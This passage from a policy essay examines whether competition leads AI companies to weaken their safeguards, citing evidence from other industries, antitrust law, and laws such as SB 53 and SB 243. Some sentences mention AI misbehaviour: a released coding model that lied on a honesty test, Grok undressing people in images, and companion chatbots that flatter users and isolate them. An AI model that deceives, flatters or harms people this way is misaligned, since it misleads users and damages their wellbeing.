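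Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that another team was probably working on it and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a competitor said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but their score on a list of quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields found similar effects in most of them. The answers concern imaginary projects, and only about a tenth of the biologists invited took part.

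If AI companies behave similarly, a system card could list nearly the same tests as before even though staff had much less time to run them. The OpenAI tester who needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities would have missed them in a one-week test, even with every test still on the list.

People can rush to finish first even when the losers still get some reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work at all, although they were less likely to get it into top journals. iSchools, an association of university information schools, describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists overestimated both their chance of losing a race and how much losing would hurt them. Managers at AI companies could make the same mistake and hurry more than their market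 requires.

Other scientists later redid the work on many of the rushed proteins, which recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. They usually had to start from scratch, so this has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A chatbot company can often correct a model more cheaply with an update, but the update doesn't help people the first version has already harmed.

### Hospitals and software licences

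Competition seems to have saved lives in English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose where to have planned treatment, while the government fixed the price hospitals received. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many alternatives nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. Death rates after heart attacks fell more where patients had more choice. A market 10% less concentrated had a death rate roughly 3% lower, and its hospitals didn't spend more.

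One difficulty is that heart attack patients arrive by ambulance and rarely choose their hospital. The researchers use heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run in general. New treatments were also spreading at the time, perhaps faster in cities, where hospitals are closer together. That could explain some of the improvement.

An earlier reform had worked out differently. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts and could negotiate their prices. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that where hospitals faced more competition, heart attack death rates were higher and waiting times were shorter. Buyers could easily see prices and waiting times but had little public information about death rates. The hospitals seem to have improved what buyers could see by letting less visible aspects of care get worse.

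Software licences show what may happen when customers rarely look at the terms. *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2008) scored 647 licences by how far they favoured the seller, and found that companies with many competitors offered much the same terms as companies with few. The study compares markets at one time rather than tracking them as competition changed, and licences could also be similar because lawyers copy the same templates. Still, companies had little reason to improve terms that buyers rarely looked at. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the licence.

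### Where do chatbots fit?

| Market | Who mainly bears the harm | Can customers see the quality that matters? | Are prices fixed? | Do customers want leniency? | Apparent effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | They see whether the car passes | Yes | Yes | Worse |
| Credit ratings | Investors | Companies see their rating, but errors take years to show | No | Yes | Worse, but disputed |
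| Structural biology | Later researchers | Partly, after publication | No prices | No, but the first to publish gets most credit | Worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Partly | Yes | No | Better |
| Software licences | Buyers | Yes, but almost nobody looks | No | No | Little or none |

When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else customers notice and want. New York's garages and England's hospitals both had fixed prices, but garage customers wanted a pass certificate and hospital patients wanted good treatment, so fixed prices alone don't determine the outcome. Free chatbots are in a similar position because rivals can't undercut them on price, so companies compete for most of their users through what the product does. Paid plans leave some room to compete on price, and a company that cuts its price may try to save money on testing that customers can't see.

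Whether customers want leniency depends on the rule. Someone who asks an image generator for a fake nude of a classmate wants leniency, as does the owner of a polluting car who wants it to pass an emissions test, and both requests harm other people. The evidence from garages applies best to cases like this. It applies less well to a general chatbot, because refusals probably drive few users away, and employers and parents often want more caution.

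Chatbots can also harm users in ways that the users enjoy, which none of these industries does to the same extent. A lonely person may well prefer a companion that flatters them and discourages them from seeing friends, whereas a patient doesn't prefer a careless surgeon. Chatbot users can therefore be harmed by leniency, as hospital patients can, and still want it, as garage customers do. The Chilean accident figures are little reassurance here, because drivers there probably found out about their bad brakes, while the user of a chatbot that agrees with everything gets no such warning.

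Safety measures also differ in how visible they are to users. Users notice a refusal immediately, so competition can quickly make refusals better or worse. They can't see testing before release, which resembles research in structural biology, where being first is rewarded and flaws are found later. Competition over parental controls is more like hospital competition after 2006 if parents can tell whether the controls work. Otherwise, it is more like hospital competition in the 1990s.

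Usage policies and safety frameworks are public, but probably few users read them, as with software licences. Competition for users is therefore unlikely to make their wording much stricter or looser. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it did not cite users preferring a chatbot with a looser framework as a reason.

The comparison with garages may also exaggerate the danger, because a garage passes a polluting car in private, while anyone can post a chatbot's worst answers online. xAI found this when Grok undressed people in publicly visible images. But the comparison may also understate the danger, because the garages were breaking the law, and New York inspected each one at least once a year and could take away its licence. An AI company that shortens its tests or relaxes a voluntary rule often breaks no law.

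## Can agreements or laws stop rivals from undercutting one another?

If companies relax their rules because rivals have laxer ones, a minimum standard that binds all of them should help. Companies could agree on one among themselves, or a government could impose one. An agreement helps by making each company more confident that its rivals will keep the standard, and a law can also make dropping it expensive. In the earlier example based on Askell and colleagues' model, a company gained 1 by dropping the standard whether or not its rival kept it. Trusting the rival would therefore not remove the incentive to drop the standard, but a fine of more than 1 would.

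### What may competitors agree on?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But courts usually rule agreements to restrict output illegal without considering the reasons for them. A joint promise to stop developing or releasing AI models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

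Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on outsiders. But companies that lose an antitrust case may have to pay triple damages, so their lawyers have good reason to advise against taking the risk.

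The features that would make an agreement effective also make it legally risky. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a careless rival can then carry on. A contract with inspections and penalties makes cheating harder, but it is also proof of an agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks it is legally safer for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others.

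Agreements about consumer products could raise the same problem. If the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok promised one another not to offer romantic role-play, adults who wanted it could complain that the companies had agreed to withhold a product. A shared age-rating scheme, like the one for video games, would probably be less open to that complaint, because each company would still decide what to sell.

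Companies can share safety information more freely, but their lawyers are wary of that too. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another model's answers. American companies all want to stop Chinese competitors from doing this, so their silence is fairly good evidence that legal fears, as well as rivalry, limit cooperation. The article isn't neutral, since it was written by people at an institute that advised the sponsors of a bill to relax antitrust law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

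### The waiver and the lawsuit

In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

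Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Lehane compared this to airlines, which can share sensitive information for safety reasons (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Amodei and Lehane may both be right about the law, because they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw without an exemption, but agreeing on how fast to improve their models is much riskier.

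On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's AI company is now called. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, to slow down, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for regulation. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

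Those statements are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Amodei and Altman promised access for outside evaluators, which doesn't obviously make a subscription worse. But the lawsuit may discourage companies from openly copying one another's safeguards, because the plaintiffs are using Altman's public reply to Amodei as evidence of a conspiracy. A cautious lawyer might advise a chief executive to adopt a competitor's safeguard without mentioning the competitor, which would make a race to the top even harder to detect.

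### What would an exemption cover?

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect some cooperation from antitrust law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about certain severe risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit AI development or release, if their only purpose was to reduce those risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but wouldn't need its approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks.

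The bill covers risks including help with biological weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states, and people losing control of AI. It doesn't cover chatbots that encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with teenagers. So it could protect an agreement about the dangers that companies' safety frameworks address, but not one about most of the content rules that users notice.

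The government would have to keep companies' notices secret. If two companies delayed their models in the same month, outsiders might not be able to tell whether they had agreed to or decided separately.

### Would shared rules protect the biggest companies?

Some critics see the request for an exemption as an attempt to suppress competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, called it "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was deeply suspicious of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

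A safety rule can give large companies an advantage over smaller ones even if they sincerely support it. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half its revenue on the audit. The companies that write a shared standard may also choose one that they already meet.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted government agencies to explain what the law allows. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and another preferred direct regulation of AI. Guidance would offer limited protection because customers could still sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require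 developers to stop at certain danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

A law can spare small companies the cost of complying by applying only to companies above a certain size. This makes sense for dangers that only the most advanced models create, but less sense for companion apps, because even a tiny company can offer sexual role-play to teenagers and may take users from a larger company that bans it.

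### Laws that leave the rules to companies

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". A law that bound those competitors would remove this reason to weaken a commitment, but the main laws so far don't set a common standard for safeguards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar requirements for companies that sign it. The code lists several risks that these companies must assess, but lets them define how much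 risk is acceptable.

SB 53 should make it harder for companies to revise their frameworks silently, which Zhu found they had often done. But it lets them choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards. A company could presumably include a competitor clause in its framework, which would let it weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without breaking its own rules.

The penalties are also small. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was then nearing $20 billion a year, or about

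$20 billion / 8,760 hours ≈ $2.3 million an hour,

so the maximum fine was worth less than half an hour of revenue. A lawsuit by the state might still worry a company more than the fine itself, because of the publicity.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53 but didn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes the framework as much thinner. It sorts risks into tiers but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforced a vague framework instead of Anthropic's detailed policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the framework was designed to be easy to satisfy.

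Anthropic gave a different explanation in December 2025, saying that the compliance framework would cover its duties under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where this went beyond the law. This makes some sense. If a company can be fined for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making a modest one, its lawyers will want the enforceable document to promise as little as possible. A second, voluntary document lets the company aim higher without risking a fine each time it falls short.

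But this also meant that SB 53 did not protect Anthropic's best-known commitment, its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy when the company dropped it in February 2026. The law didn't cause that decision, since Anthropic could have done the same without it. Still, a law that holds companies to their commitments can give them a reason to commit to less.

### Chatbot laws for minors

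Some state laws specify more precisely what companies' products must do. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. They must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Rivals covered by the law therefore can't lawfully win users in California by leaving these protections out.

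A company can still gain an advantage if the law doesn't cover its product. SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts some others, such as those used only for customer service. Far more American teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.ai, so a law that covered only specialised companion apps would miss most of these teenagers' conversations. It might also push some companion users towards general chatbots subject to fewer legal requirements.

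Companies lobby over which products a law covers as well as what it requires. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that Google has been helping to write state laws while pushing for loopholes in them, and that technology companies want to exempt some of their key products. Some exemptions are reasonable, since a chatbot that only tracks parcels has little need for a procedure for responding to suicidal users. But if a law exempted Google's chatbot and not a competitor's, it would create unequal competition that a law covering both could have prevented.

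A law can also be too broad. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology industry groups had lobbied against the bill. Newsom said it was so broad that it might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

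### Have legal rules held where voluntary ones slipped?

There is little evidence yet that laws like SB 53 make companies follow their frameworks more closely. Gallagher describes a clear case of a company failing to follow its framework before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 might have given California grounds to challenge the release.

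Similar disputes continued after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model with that rating in case it acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. That month, Google released an update that more than doubled a Gemini model's score on a reasoning test, and at first relied on safety evaluations of the earlier model. It later said it had done additional evaluations. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a release.

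Bans on specific conduct seem to have worked better. Laws in many countries restricted undressing real people in pictures. They didn't stop xAI from letting Grok do it, but no leading rival followed, whereas OpenAI planned to allow written erotica for adults, which is usually legal. This is only suggestive, because fake nudes of real people also do more obvious harm, and OpenAI might have refused to make them even without a law.

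A precise rule also needs independent checks, because an AI company that tests its own model could manipulate the results. Car inspectors probably manipulated test results when one state tightened its emissions limits.

### What is before Congress?

By early December 2026, none of the main federal proposals had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

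| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to outsiders, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

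The MONITOR Act would do the most to stop a company from releasing a model early to beat its competitors, because they would need approval too. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three proposals focus on advanced models, so they would probably do little about a competitor's looser rules on flattery or romantic role-play. They would leave stronger state laws in place. In contrast, the White House recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks nationally.

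Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January, including the antitrust exemption, will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, warned in September that passing anything soon would be difficult. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, as Parekh notes, which may improve the chances of stricter rules. But President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and could veto a bill.
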